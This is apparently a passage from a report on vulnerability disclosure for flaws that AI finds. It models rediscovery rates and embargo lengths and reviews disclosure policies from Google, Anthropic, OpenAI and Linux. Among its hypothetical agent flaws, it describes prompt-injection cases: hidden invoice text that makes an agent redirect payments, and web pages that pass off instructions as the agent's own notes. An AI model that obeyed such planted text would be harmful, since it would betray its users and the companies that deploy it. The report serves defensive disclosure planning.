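Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, measured how easily small or inexpensive models could rediscover known flaws. They tested ten models on 95 flaws from eight open-source projects. For each flaw, a model received the files containing it, typically about 900 lines, and made four attempts. To score, it had to identify the right code, cause, attack and effect. In runs where the models also prepared a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 were found by none.

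The programming language made a large difference. The middle-ranking model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws. Repeated attempts also helped. On average, a single attempt found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts. All the authors work for AISLE, whose AI system had discovered the flaws, so every flaw in the test was one that AI could find. The easy share would probably be smaller among flaws that people found by hand.

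A finder can run a similar test on their own flaw, preferably with a downloaded model to keep the details private. In Simecek and colleagues' study, twelve attempts at each of the 95 flaws, divided among three cheap models, cost $66, or about six cents per attempt. If a cheap model finds the flaw in most of 20 attempts, others can easily find it too. If all 20 fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, so someone who makes hundreds of attempts may still find the flaw. The test also leaves out the work of choosing which file to read.

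#### Where people look

A flaw's discovery rate depends on how easy it is to find and on how much people search for flaws of its type, and searchers concentrate on certain types. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that they focused on memory corruption (errors that let a program damage its own memory) because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease". Many of these flaws are in C code, where Simecek and colleagues found that cheap models did worst. A flaw that is hard to find in any one attempt can therefore still have a high discovery rate, because well-funded groups make many attempts.

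Agents seem to attract repeated searches for the same type of flaw. *X.js* (2026) examines security notices for packages that run on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Almost half of the notices published in 2026 concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. The gap between notices of the same type of flaw in a package was typically days for AI agents and tools, but years for established libraries. The later flaw may be in different code, and one research team may have found both, so these figures are not rediscovery rates. But a finder who sees the vendor publish a notice about a similar flaw should expect others to find theirs sooner.

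#### How many of the finders are hostile

No study has measured what share of finders are hostile, and duplicate reports can be misleading about how that share is changing. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models the rules, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations, that bounty platforms have introduced against worthless AI-written reports. These rules make reporting more burdensome for researchers but don't affect attackers, who never use the platform. In the model's main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9.

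That model keeps the number of attackers fixed. If there were three, a number chosen only for illustration, their share of the searchers would rise from about 10% to 25%. The vendor would probably receive fewer duplicate reports and might conclude that its flaws had become harder to find, although the attackers were still searching. Oyama and colleagues derived their result from assumptions about how people respond to costs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still a reason to estimate the hostile rate separately instead of assuming that it rises and falls with the number of reports.

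#### What a stronger model changes

A model release abruptly raises the rediscovery rate. If the rate is r₁ until the release on day T and r₂ afterwards, the chance of rediscovery by a later day *t* is 1 − exp[−r₁T − r₂(t − T)]. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rate is 0.002 a day for the first 60 days and 0.02 a day after the release. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days is then 51%, compared with 16% without the release. A finder who thinks there is an even chance of the release happening on day 60 can average the two and use 34%.

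### Estimating how many flaws exist

Rescorla's argument depended on how many flaws a product contains, which nobody can count directly. Biologists have the same problem with animals, and in *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested borrowing their method. A biologist catches and marks some frogs, releases them, and later catches a second group. The share of marked frogs in the second group should about equal the share of the whole population that the biologist marked.

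If two teams search the same software, the estimated total number of flaws is the number team A found times the number team B found, divided by the number both found. For example, if A finds 40 flaws, B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100 flaws. The teams have found 58 different flaws between them, so an estimated 42 remain. For small samples, Geer recommends adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result, which gives about 97 here.

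This works only if the two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, but both teams use the same AI model and so have 24 finds in common instead of 12. The estimate drops to 50. The teams have found 46 different flaws, so they would think only four remained, when there are 54. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find cause the same error even if the teams use different tools.

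Nothing in the estimate shows when this happens. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version with three lists, using it to count actions missing from an AI agent's logs. When the test made losses 20% more likely for actions that one log could not record, the method's 95% intervals were barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19% of the time. One remedy Geer describes is to divide flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately, but this needs enough shared finds in every group.

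There may also be no fixed total to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that the supply is effectively unlimited. Developers also keep adding flaws with new code. A two-team estimate is better understood as the number of flaws that those teams' methods can find.

For a finder, the overlap is usually more useful than the total. In the case with 12 shared finds, B found 30% of A's flaws, but when both teams used the same model, B found 60%. If most other searchers also use that model, 60% is the better guide to how many of A's flaws the next team will find. Sharing a model makes the count of remaining flaws unreliable, but the overlap still shows how often teams that share it find the same flaws.

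### A procedure for a particular flaw

1. Classify the flaw as a code flaw, a design flaw or a model weakness, and decide whether finding it again means finding the same route or only the same underlying pattern.

2. Pick the baseline from the most similar situation, and write down its chances at 30 and 90 days. Vendor records suit a finder who has reported the flaw, and RAND's data suit one who has told nobody. For a familiar mistake in heavily searched open code, start from one-third and calculate it with both the 30-day and the 90-day window.

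3. Adjust the daily rate for the number of searchers, their effort, the tools they share and the ease of finding the flaw. Change the rate and not the percentage, because doubling the rate behind a 33% chance gives 56%, not 67%. No study supplies these multipliers, so they are judgments. A factor of two either way is reasonable on general grounds, but a larger one needs specific evidence, such as a test with a cheap model.

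4. State low, middle and high estimates at both dates, with the reasons for each. Estimate the hostile rate separately. If there is no evidence about it, try several shares instead of treating one guess as a fact.

5. Update the estimate when a duplicate report arrives, when somebody publishes a similar flaw or a revealing code change, or when a stronger model comes out. If time passes with no duplicate, lower the estimate a little, but only if the vendor would tell the finder about one.

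### Three hypothetical agent flaws

The three flaws below are invented, and their rates are a matter of judgment. The estimates assume that each flaw stays unfixed, and they count any new finder, honest or hostile.

#### A code flaw in a popular coding agent

An open-source coding agent is supposed to read only the user's project folder, but it checks just the first letters of a folder's name, so it will also open a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way. The finder has reported this flaw to the vendor. A cheap model given the right file finds it in 14 of 20 attempts.

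The low estimate assumes that a third of such flaws have a second finder within 90 days, which gives a 13% chance of rediscovery within 30 days and 33% within 90. For the middle estimate, the finder thinks there is an even chance that the flaw belongs to an easy group with a rate of 0.03 a day, close to the rate for Chrome's easy flaws after allowing for patches. Otherwise, the flaw has the same rate as in the low estimate, and the mixture formula gives 36% within 30 days and 63% within 90. The high estimate assumes that a third of such flaws have a second finder within 30 days, then doubles that rate because so many people are searching coding agents for flaws. This gives 56% within 30 days and 91% within 90.

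If one finder in ten were hostile, the middle estimate for a hostile discovery would be 5% within 30 days and 14% within 90.

#### A design flaw in a closed business agent

A hosted agent reads suppliers' invoices and can change the bank details a company uses to pay them. Hidden text in an invoice can make the agent redirect future payments to a stranger. The product has a few hundred corporate customers, and its code is private. This type of attack is well known, so the estimate covers only the chance that someone else applies it to this product.

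For the low estimate, the finder uses the upper RAND figure for a new private exploit, which gives 2% at 30 days and 6% at 90. For the middle estimate, the finder doubles the browser rate to 0.0024 a day because prompt injection is so familiar, which gives 7% and 19%. For the high estimate, the finder starts at 0.0045 a day and assumes that somebody publishes a similar attack on day 30 and that the resulting attention triples the rate, which gives 13% and 61%. Most of the difference between the middle and high estimates at 90 days comes from the assumed publication.

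#### A model weakness in a hosted agent

An agent follows instructions in a web page if they look like notes that the agent wrote earlier in the same task. The finder has one exact text that works, but many other wordings probably would too. The chance of someone else finding that exact text is near zero, and estimating it would be of little use to the finder, so the estimate covers anyone who finds the general technique.

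None of the measured baselines fits this flaw, because they come from ordinary software and from a contest that excluded most attacks on the model alone, so the finder has to guess each part of the rate. Suppose 200 people are probing the model, each tries one new idea a week, and one idea in 2,000 leads to this technique. That is about 0.014 rediscoveries a day, which gives a 35% chance that someone else finds the flaw within 30 days and a 72% chance within 90. The chances would be 4% and 12% with a tenth of that effort, and 72% and 98% with three times as much.

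| Hypothetical flaw | Day | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in a popular open-source agent | 30 | 13% | 36% | 56% |
| | 90 | 33% | 63% | 91% |
| Design flaw in a closed business agent | 30 | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| | 90 | 6% | 19% | 61% |
| Model weakness in a hosted agent | 30 | 4% | 35% | 72% |
| | 90 | 12% | 72% | 98% |

The estimate for the code flaw is the most useful, because even its low figure is substantial. The range for the model weakness is too wide to put much confidence in the middle figure. Testing how many different wordings work, and how quickly someone who knows only the general idea can write one that does, would help a finder in that position more than refining the arithmetic.

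#### Updating the code flaw

Suppose a second report of the folder flaw arrives on day 10. Under the middle estimate, the chance that the flaw belongs to the easy group rises from 50% to 84%, and the chance that another party finds it in the following 30 days is 52%. The 52% figure may be too high, since the two-group model predicted far too many third finders for Chrome.

If no report has arrived by day 30, the chance that the flaw is easy to find falls to 32%, and the chance of a discovery in the next 30 days is 27%. Those figures assume that anyone else who finds the flaw would report it. A hostile finder would not, so the chance that a hostile party already has it should fall much less.

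### How an estimator would learn of being wrong

The outcome for a single flaw is weak evidence of whether its forecast was accurate. A 63% forecast leaves a 37% chance that nobody else finds the flaw, so 90 days without a rediscovery would not refute it. The finder, or preferably a company or coordinator that handles many flaws, should record each forecast before the result is known and then compare groups of forecasts with their results. Among ten unrelated flaws with a forecast of 30% each, other people should find about three. If they found none, the forecasts would probably be too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

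Estimating how soon others will find a flaw requires better information than vendors usually provide. A finder can ask the vendor to share the date of every duplicate report, including those that arrive after the fix, and whether the later finder had seen any public hint of the flaw. After publication, other researchers may come forward with dated notes showing that they had already found it. Companies that run the agent can search their old logs for the exploit, although the logs may be incomplete.

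Forecasts that are too low are easier to detect than forecasts that seem too high. If several supposedly obscure flaws are reported again in their first week, the estimator has misjudged how hard they were to find. But when no duplicate report arrives, the estimator can't tell whether nobody found the flaw or somebody found it and kept it secret. An estimator who has heard of fewer duplicates than expected should therefore lower future forecasts of duplicate reports before lowering the estimated risk from hostile finders.

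## Setting the length of an embargo

A high rediscovery rate lowers the value of secrecy, because an attacker may already have the flaw. Many arguments for short embargoes conclude from this that flaws should be published early, but publishing an unfixed flaw informs every attacker at once, including those who would never have found it. A short deadline therefore helps users mainly by making the fix arrive sooner, and it can hurt them if the fix is late anyway.

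### A model of a 30-day deadline

Suppose a flaw does one unit of harm on each day that an attacker knows about it and no fix exists. Without a deadline, the vendor takes 60 days to fix it. If the finder sets a 30-day deadline, the vendor has a fix ready on day 30 with probability *p*. If the fix isn't ready, the finder publishes the flaw on day 30 anyway, and every attacker knows about it for the 30 days until the fix arrives.

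Let *r* now cover only hostile finders. Adding up 1 − exp(−rt), the chance that one of them has found the flaw, over the first T days gives the expected number of days on which an attacker knows about it:

H(T) = T − [1 − exp(−rT)]/r

If hostile rediscovery reaches a third in 90 days, r is 0.0045. H(30) is then 1.9 days and H(60) is 7.4 days, so the second month of secrecy adds 5.5 days of exposure on average. Users avoid those 5.5 days if the vendor meets the deadline, but if the vendor misses it, they are exposed for the whole second month, 24.5 days more than if the flaw had stayed secret. The gain and the loss balance when 5.5p = 24.5(1 − p), which gives a p of about 0.82.

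In general, the deadline pays if

p > 1 − [H(60) − H(30)]/30

The right-hand side is the average chance, over the second month, that no attacker has found the flaw yet.

| Hostile rediscovery | Exposed days by day 30 | Exposed days by day 60 | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND's old stockpile) | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| One-third in 90 days | 1.9 | 7.4 | 0.82 |
| One-third in 30 days | 5.3 | 18.9 | 0.55 |

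If the deadline has no effect on the vendor, p is zero and publication on day 30 does more harm than silence at every discovery rate, though the difference shrinks as the rate rises.

#### Changing the assumptions

The thresholds move a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | One-third in 90 days | One-third in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Only one finder in ten is hostile | 0.98 | 0.94 |
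| A day after publication does five times the harm of a day with one secret attacker | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Half the exposed users protect themselves once the flaw is public | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| After a missed deadline, the vendor needs 10 more days instead of 30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Without pressure, the fix would take 120 days | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The share of finders who are hostile matters most and is the least known. The one-third figures come from duplicate reports by honest researchers, so they don't measure it. If only a tenth of finders are hostile, a 30-day deadline is justified only if the vendor almost always meets it, even for flaws that researchers often rediscover.

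The last three changes favour the deadline. Publication can warn users as well as attackers, and a vendor often works faster once a flaw is public. In the most favourable case the threshold is zero, so the deadline is worthwhile even if the vendor always misses it, because publication brings the fix forward from day 60 to day 40.

Only fixes that work should count towards p. Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak, for example, was incomplete. If a deadline leads to a hasty patch that leaves the flaw in place, it does little for users and may give attackers a hint.

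Evidence on p is thin, but it suggests large differences between vendors. According to the figures in *SoK*, Chrome's median time to fix AI-credited reports was under a month in 2026, so more than half of those flaws would have been fixed within 30 days even without a 30-day deadline. The median for the Zero Day Initiative's cases, which involve many vendors, is more than three months, so far fewer than half would have met a 30-day deadline unless it had changed how the vendors worked.

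### Project Zero's timetable

Two prominent finders shortened their deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. The first was Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws. Silvanovich explained in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that vendors previously had 90 days to produce a fix, and users had another 30 to install it. The team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. That period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

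Vendors that patch early benefit from this arrangement. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details still come out on day 90, so users have 43 days to install the patch. They would have no time if the vendor patched on day 90. Silvanovich dropped the separate 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

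The team also wanted a rule it could automate. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it could no longer keep up with arguing with each vendor over whether a bug was really fixed. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the date. Evidence of attacks on real users shortens the deadline to seven days. The team can also grant an extension if publication would cause very wide harm. It has done so five times in twelve years, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

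Silvanovich gives the vendors' worries as the reason for moving gradually. An immediate change would have exposed unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. The model supports shortening the deadline in steps, because the third month of secrecy is worth less than the second. By then an attacker is more likely to have the flaw already. For a vendor that would otherwise take 90 days, a 60-day deadline is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.71 when hostile rediscovery reaches a third in 90 days, or 0.37 when it reaches a third in 30. For cutting 60 days to 30, the thresholds are 0.82 and 0.55.

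#### Whether severity should matter

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. In the model, severity multiplies the harm on both sides of the comparison, so it doesn't change the threshold.

That reasoning holds for one flaw considered alone. When a vendor has more reports than it can handle, the time its developers spend on mild flaws delays fixes for dangerous ones. Project Zero avoids much of this problem by reporting only flaws of substantial severity, but a finder who reports everything cannot.

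### Anthropic's shorter windows

On 16 November, Anthropic announced that from 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for all. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery but publishes no rate, so outsiders cannot include its experience in the embargo-length model.

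If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45. But it will negotiate a longer period for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Flaws under active attack keep their seven-day limit. The new periods do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

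A deadline affects a vendor only if the vendor expects the finder to enforce it. Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws passed its old 90-day limit without publication, and it is now giving their maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic had confirmed patches for only 12% of the flaws it had identified across 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That share is far below any threshold in the first table, but many of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers who saw deadlines pass without publication had little reason to hurry. The 12% is therefore better evidence of overload than of how maintainers would respond to an enforced deadline.

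### OpenAI and the PHP embargo

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, sets no deadline for publishing them. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, including active attacks, an unresponsive vendor, or a vendor that has not acted with "appropriate diligence". The lack of a deadline spares a slow but honest vendor from having an unfixed flaw published. It also removes most of the pressure that makes a deadline useful, since a vendor cannot tell in advance when OpenAI would publish without its consent.

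In October 2026 OpenAI added a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use strong models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need a head start, such as hosting companies and makers of web filters, prepare protections.
3. Governments join the response.
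4. Once the fix and the publication plan have settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The maintainers decide who learns of the flaw early, considering how much each organisation can protect, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. The participants revisit the timing if attacks begin, details leak, a public patch reveals the flaw, or work on the fix stalls. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should be.

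The plan grew out of an embargo on flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of reports. The security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, reported the first flaw on 11 August. Another firm, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI reported the same root cause on 18 September with further ways to attack it. The Wiz report is the clearest rediscovery, because Calif was already working with OpenAI and its model. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* also describes Wiz's discovery of both flaws as independent.

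The embargo failed near its end. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Half an hour after PHP announced the new date, Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of software, shipped the fix more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral breach and said it had found no working public exploit.

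*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) cites a report from Amazon's cloud division of attempted attacks before publication, though it was unclear whether any had worked on real systems. An embargo agreement that allows early release after "exploitation" should therefore specify whether a failed attempt counts and who decides.

PHP is a difficult case for a strict 30-day rule. The deadline would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the release. The fix involved deep parts of the language in every supported version, and nobody knows whether a deadline would have sped it up. If it had not, publishing at the deadline would have exposed a large part of the web for six weeks. But the embargo lasted 71 days, and a second party had reported the flaw within 13 days. Protections that do not depend on the final patch, such as the web filters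 in OpenAI's second stage, could have come earlier in either case.

### The Linux rule on bugs found with AI

The Linux kernel team has gone furthest towards immediate publication. It requires reporters to treat AI-found bugs as public, a rule that came out of an exchange between Linus Torvalds and Willy Tarreau on 6 May 2026. Torvalds argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is by definition not secret. Bug reporters also cannot see each other's submissions to a private list, Tom's Hardware notes, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates.

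Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this was "only 99.9% true". He wanted an exception for people who have guided a model through long and unusual work, since they may have found something that nobody else will, but he admitted that most reporters wrongly believe they qualify. The final Linux kernel documentation includes neither this exception nor Torvalds's limit to standard tools. Its rule applies to anyone who used AI assistance to identify the bug. The reporter posts a description publicly but shares the *reproducer*, the code that triggers the bug, only with maintainers who ask.

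This rule can be tested with the model too. If private handling would take 60 days, immediate publication does less harm only if it leads to a fix within H(60) days. That limit is 19 days if hostile rediscovery reaches a third in 30 days, and about 7 days if it takes 90 days to reach a third. If private handling would take only 20 days, the limit at the faster rediscovery rate drops to about two and a half days. Immediate publication is much easier to defend for the flaws that prompted the rule, because several researchers reported them within two days. If hostile finders were as quick, with a rate of 0.5 a day, attackers would know about such a flaw for 18 of the 20 days even under private handling.

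The rule is therefore sensible for bugs that an ordinary model finds easily, but too broad for the rest. In David and Gervais's experiment, public models mostly missed six flaws linked to Mythos, which suggests that the exceptions may be more common than Tarreau's one in a thousand. Withholding the reproducer reduces the harm from a mistake, but perhaps not by much. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains web software for the language OCaml, saw attackers probing for a flaw minutes after he proposed its fix in public. He adds in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that a rough idea of the bug was enough for AI agents to find it.

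For other bugs, the kernel team counts its embargo from when a fix is ready. It will then wait up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to coordinate testing and large rollouts. This avoids most of the problem in the model, because the embargo covers a flaw that already has a fix. The policy does not limit how long the fix may take to develop.

In the oss-security thread, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle wrote that the developers of three programs that translate internet names also appeared to share the doubts about embargoes. Tarreau wrote in an April message to that list that "embargoes now play against security", since users stay exposed for as long as nobody acts. This is a reason to act quickly, but it supports publication only where publication is the quickest way to get a fix.

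### Objections to short deadlines

#### Vendors

Besides the danger of publishing unfixed flaws, vendors gave Silvanovich two objections to strict deadlines. They said a strict deadline from one finder would push that finder's bugs ahead of more serious bugs from others, and that vendors who cannot meet a deadline might stop trying.

Project Zero's gradual schedule partly answers the second objection, since it gives vendors more than a year to prepare for a 30-day deadline. The first is harder to answer, because vendors will give a famous team's deadline more weight than a stranger's report, however serious the flaw the stranger reports. Finders could reduce this problem by using similar deadlines and by agreeing to an extension when a vendor shows that it is working on a more serious flaw. Such extensions would bring back the case-by-case negotiation that Project Zero wanted to end.

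#### Red Hat

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to companies, objects that the speed of AI cannot override a process that depends on human trust (Fox, 2026, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*). MuyLinux's Spanish article *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) says experts still have to confirm each finding, judge its real effect, develop a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software.

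This is a good reason to doubt that p will rise as fast as models improve. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed 948 Linux flaws and wrote patches for them in one run, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. If they had all arrived at once with a 30-day deadline, maintainers would have had to review about 32 patches a day.

The objection does not justify long embargoes. In its disclosure policy, Red Hat prefers embargoes of less than 30 days and tries to keep the dates realistic. Trust between the parties matters more as embargoes get shorter, because they have less time to recover if someone breaks the agreement.

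In a related defence, *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, an employee of the security company Semgrep who writes as Space Rogue (2026) argues that publishing early wastes defenders' time to prepare. Semgrep had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw and used it to prepare detection tools and customer notices. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor's patch was out. The complaint is fair, but it supports keeping to an agreed date more than setting a distant one, since Semgrep's preparations took hours.

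#### Volunteer maintainers

Short deadlines are hardest on unpaid developers. If a project can fix 20 flaws a month and receives 100, then p is at most 0.2 for the batch, and strict 30-day deadlines would reveal at least 80 unfixed flaws to attackers. Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and by including a patch or temporary protection where it can. A finder with a large batch should start each flaw's deadline period when the project can work on it, beginning with the flaws that are most dangerous and easiest to find.

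Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, starts from the same overload but argues for nearly the opposite of long embargoes, because secrecy itself slows volunteers down. They cannot use their public code repository, automated tests or outside reviewers without revealing the fix, and they have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers praises the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, for moving reports of low and medium severity to their public bug tracker.

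Bressers calls the expected benefits speculation and accepts that a critical flaw left in public for months might help attackers. The argument is persuasive for mild flaws, because the possible harm is small and the saved effort can go to serious ones. Low severity can justify either a longer embargo or none. Anthropic gives maintainers more private time for a mild flaw, while curl doesn't keep it secret, and both are trying to save scarce developer time. Since curl's developers chose their own policy, a finder should follow a project's stated preference for mild flaws before applying a general rule.

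### Windows for flaws in agents

Project Zero, Anthropic and the kernel team were all responding to flaws that AI finds in software generally, so applying these periods to flaws in AI agents is an inference. The inference is strongest for code flaws in installed tools, because those tools are ordinary software and their flaws collided often at Pwn2Own. It is weaker for hosted services, where one company can change every copy at once, and weakest for flaws that nobody can fully fix.

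A vendor's disclosure policy may set no end date for the embargo. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report flaws in its products to stay silent until a fix or "sufficient mitigation" is in place, and only then agrees on a timetable for publication. The policy does not cover jailbreaks. A finder who wants a deadline should propose one in the first message, before promising confidentiality.

#### Hosted services

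For a code flaw in a hosted agent, the embargo should last days, because users have nothing to install and the vendor can switch off the affected feature while it works on a repair. Vendors have so far taken much longer, between one and five months, to release fixes for EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the later Copilot attack that used a font. Those attacks also involved design flaws and model weaknesses, which take longer to address than a faulty filter.

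The record is a reason for caution when a vendor misses a very short deadline. If the vendor would take 30 days to fix the flaw without pressure and the finder allows seven, publishing everything on day 7 is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.92 when hostile rediscovery reaches a third in 90 days, or 0.78 when it reaches a third in 30. Few finders could be that sure a vendor would meet the deadline. A better response to a missed seven-day deadline is to tell the companies that use the agent which feature to turn off, and to publish the full details later.

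#### Installed tools

A flaw in a coding agent that runs on a laptop needs an embargo of weeks, since the vendor has to build and test a release and users have to install it. For the invented folder flaw from the estimating procedure, the middle estimate implies that a 30-day deadline is better than waiting 60 days for a fix if p, the chance that the vendor meets the deadline, is high enough. It must exceed 0.54 if every other finder is hostile, and 0.93 if only one in ten is. Correcting how a program compares folder names is a small job that a funded vendor should finish within 30 days well over nine times in ten, so the deadline is reasonable even if only one in ten other finders is hostile.

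The Linux kernel's 7-day limit is a good model for coordinating the release once a fix is ready. Waiting longer keeps the fix from users who would have installed it promptly.

#### Design flaws without a complete fix

Many design flaws have no available fix, so the finder should set dates for an interim protection and for a warning to deployers. A warning helps deployers narrow the agent's permissions or require human approval for risky actions, but it also gives attackers a clue. Lorenc's team at Chainguard used a leading model to find the PHP bugs the same night a researcher mentioned that one was coming.

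Suppose that attackers find the flaw in the invented agent, which reads invoices and can change a supplier's bank details, at its middle rate of 0.0024 a day, and that a public warning would triple this rate. Over 90 days, the warning would raise the expected number of days on which an attacker knows the flaw from about 9 to 24. It would still reduce the total harm if it led customers to remove more than about 62% of their exposure, for example by requiring a phone call before any change of bank details. With only a few hundred customers, the vendor can warn them privately, which should alert fewer attackers and make the warning easier to justify.

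Syed and Khan make a similar separation in a proposed system for managing disclosures. A private report to the vendor can go out on credible but incomplete evidence. An emergency notice needs an urgent signal, a responsible person's approval and content limited to what defenders need. A full public advisory has to meet stricter conditions. They tested only whether their software enforced its own rules on invented cases, not whether the system prevents attacks. The separation is still useful because a warning can go out before a patch is ready.

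Model weaknesses need much the same treatment, with a filter as the interim protection and less confidence in any particular number of days.

#### Several vendors with the same pattern

When the same attack works on several agents, the first vendor to publish a fix shows attackers what to try on the others. The finder should therefore tell all the affected vendors together and give them the same disclosure date. Waiting until every vendor is ready can take a long time. If five vendors each independently have an 80% chance of finishing a fix within 30 days, the chance that all five finish by then is 33%. A fixed date keeps users from all having to wait for the slowest vendor, and any vendor that will miss it should provide a temporary protection.

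Leaks become more likely as more people learn about a flaw. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky coordinated the release of patches for a flaw in the internet's domain name system, and urged other researchers not to speculate about it in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the release. Moussouris, who helped to organise that effort, thinks today's research community is too large for such requests to work.

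Telling distributors and large customers late in the embargo reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose 20 of them each have a 0.1% chance per day of leaking the flaw. The chance of a leak is 45% if they all know for 30 days, but 13% if they learn only in the final week. The participants should also agree beforehand on what to do after a leak. Red Hat immediately discloses the flaw publicly, so that customers at least know about the danger.

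#### Suggested windows

The periods below are judgments based on both the model and the policies of 2026. Each period starts with a report that the vendor can reproduce. Evidence of real attacks should cut the remaining time to seven days at most, with an immediate warning to deployers. A second independent report should also shorten the remaining time. ROI AI pointed out in the oss-security thread that duplicate reports are a good signal of what to fix first.

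| Flaw in an agent | Suggested window | Shorten it if | Extend it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in a hosted service | 7 days to fix it or switch off the feature; otherwise warn deployers, and publish by day 30 | A cheap public model finds the flaw, or someone publishes a similar one | The feature is essential to users and a tested fix has a firm date |
| Code flaw in an installed tool | 30 days for a fix, then up to 7 to coordinate its release | The code is public and many people are searching it | Volunteers maintain the tool, or a first fix proved incomplete |
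| Design flaw without a complete fix | 14 days for an interim protection and a private warning to deployers; a public description by day 45 | Deployers can protect themselves with a simple setting | The warning would reveal the attack and deployers could do little with it |
| Model weakness | 30 days for a filter; a general public warning by day 45 | Many different wordings work, or the technique is already circulating | The technique took unusual effort to find and the vendor is retraining the model |
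| Pattern shared by several vendors | One date for all, about 45 days away; wider circle told in the last week | One vendor's patch reveals the pattern, or details leak | Vendors covering most users need a change to a shared standard |

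## Deciding how much of an exploit to publish

When an embargo ends, the finder still has to decide how much to reveal. They can name the product and a workaround one week, explain the flaw the next, and keep the working attack private for another month. Withholding the attack helps users if a fix is on the way and attackers would need a long time to rebuild the attack, but it does little if attackers can work it out from a short description or the public patch.

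### Four levels of detail

In the hypothetical folder flaw from the estimating procedure, a coding agent checks only the first letters of a folder's name. The finder could announce only that a popular coding agent has a serious flaw. A fuller notice would name the agent and advise people to run it in an account that holds no other files. An explanation would describe the faulty name check, and an exploit would be a project that makes the agent open a neighbouring folder.

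| Detail published | What defenders gain | What attackers are spared |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Time to prepare for an urgent update | Very little, unless only a few products fit the hint |
| Product and mitigation | A way to protect themselves before the fix | Choosing a target, and sometimes finding the faulty part |
| How it works | A way to search old logs and check similar products | Finding the flaw, which can take minutes or months |
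| Working exploit | A test of whether the fix works | Building the attack, which can take minutes or weeks |

Publishing one level of detail about a flaw often reveals the next. Advice to switch off a feature shows attackers where to look. Anyone who reads that an agent compares only the first letters of a name can write the exploit in minutes, so there is no point in withholding the exploit. There is more reason to withhold an exploit for a memory error in a browser, because an attacker who understands the error still has to get past the browser's other protections.

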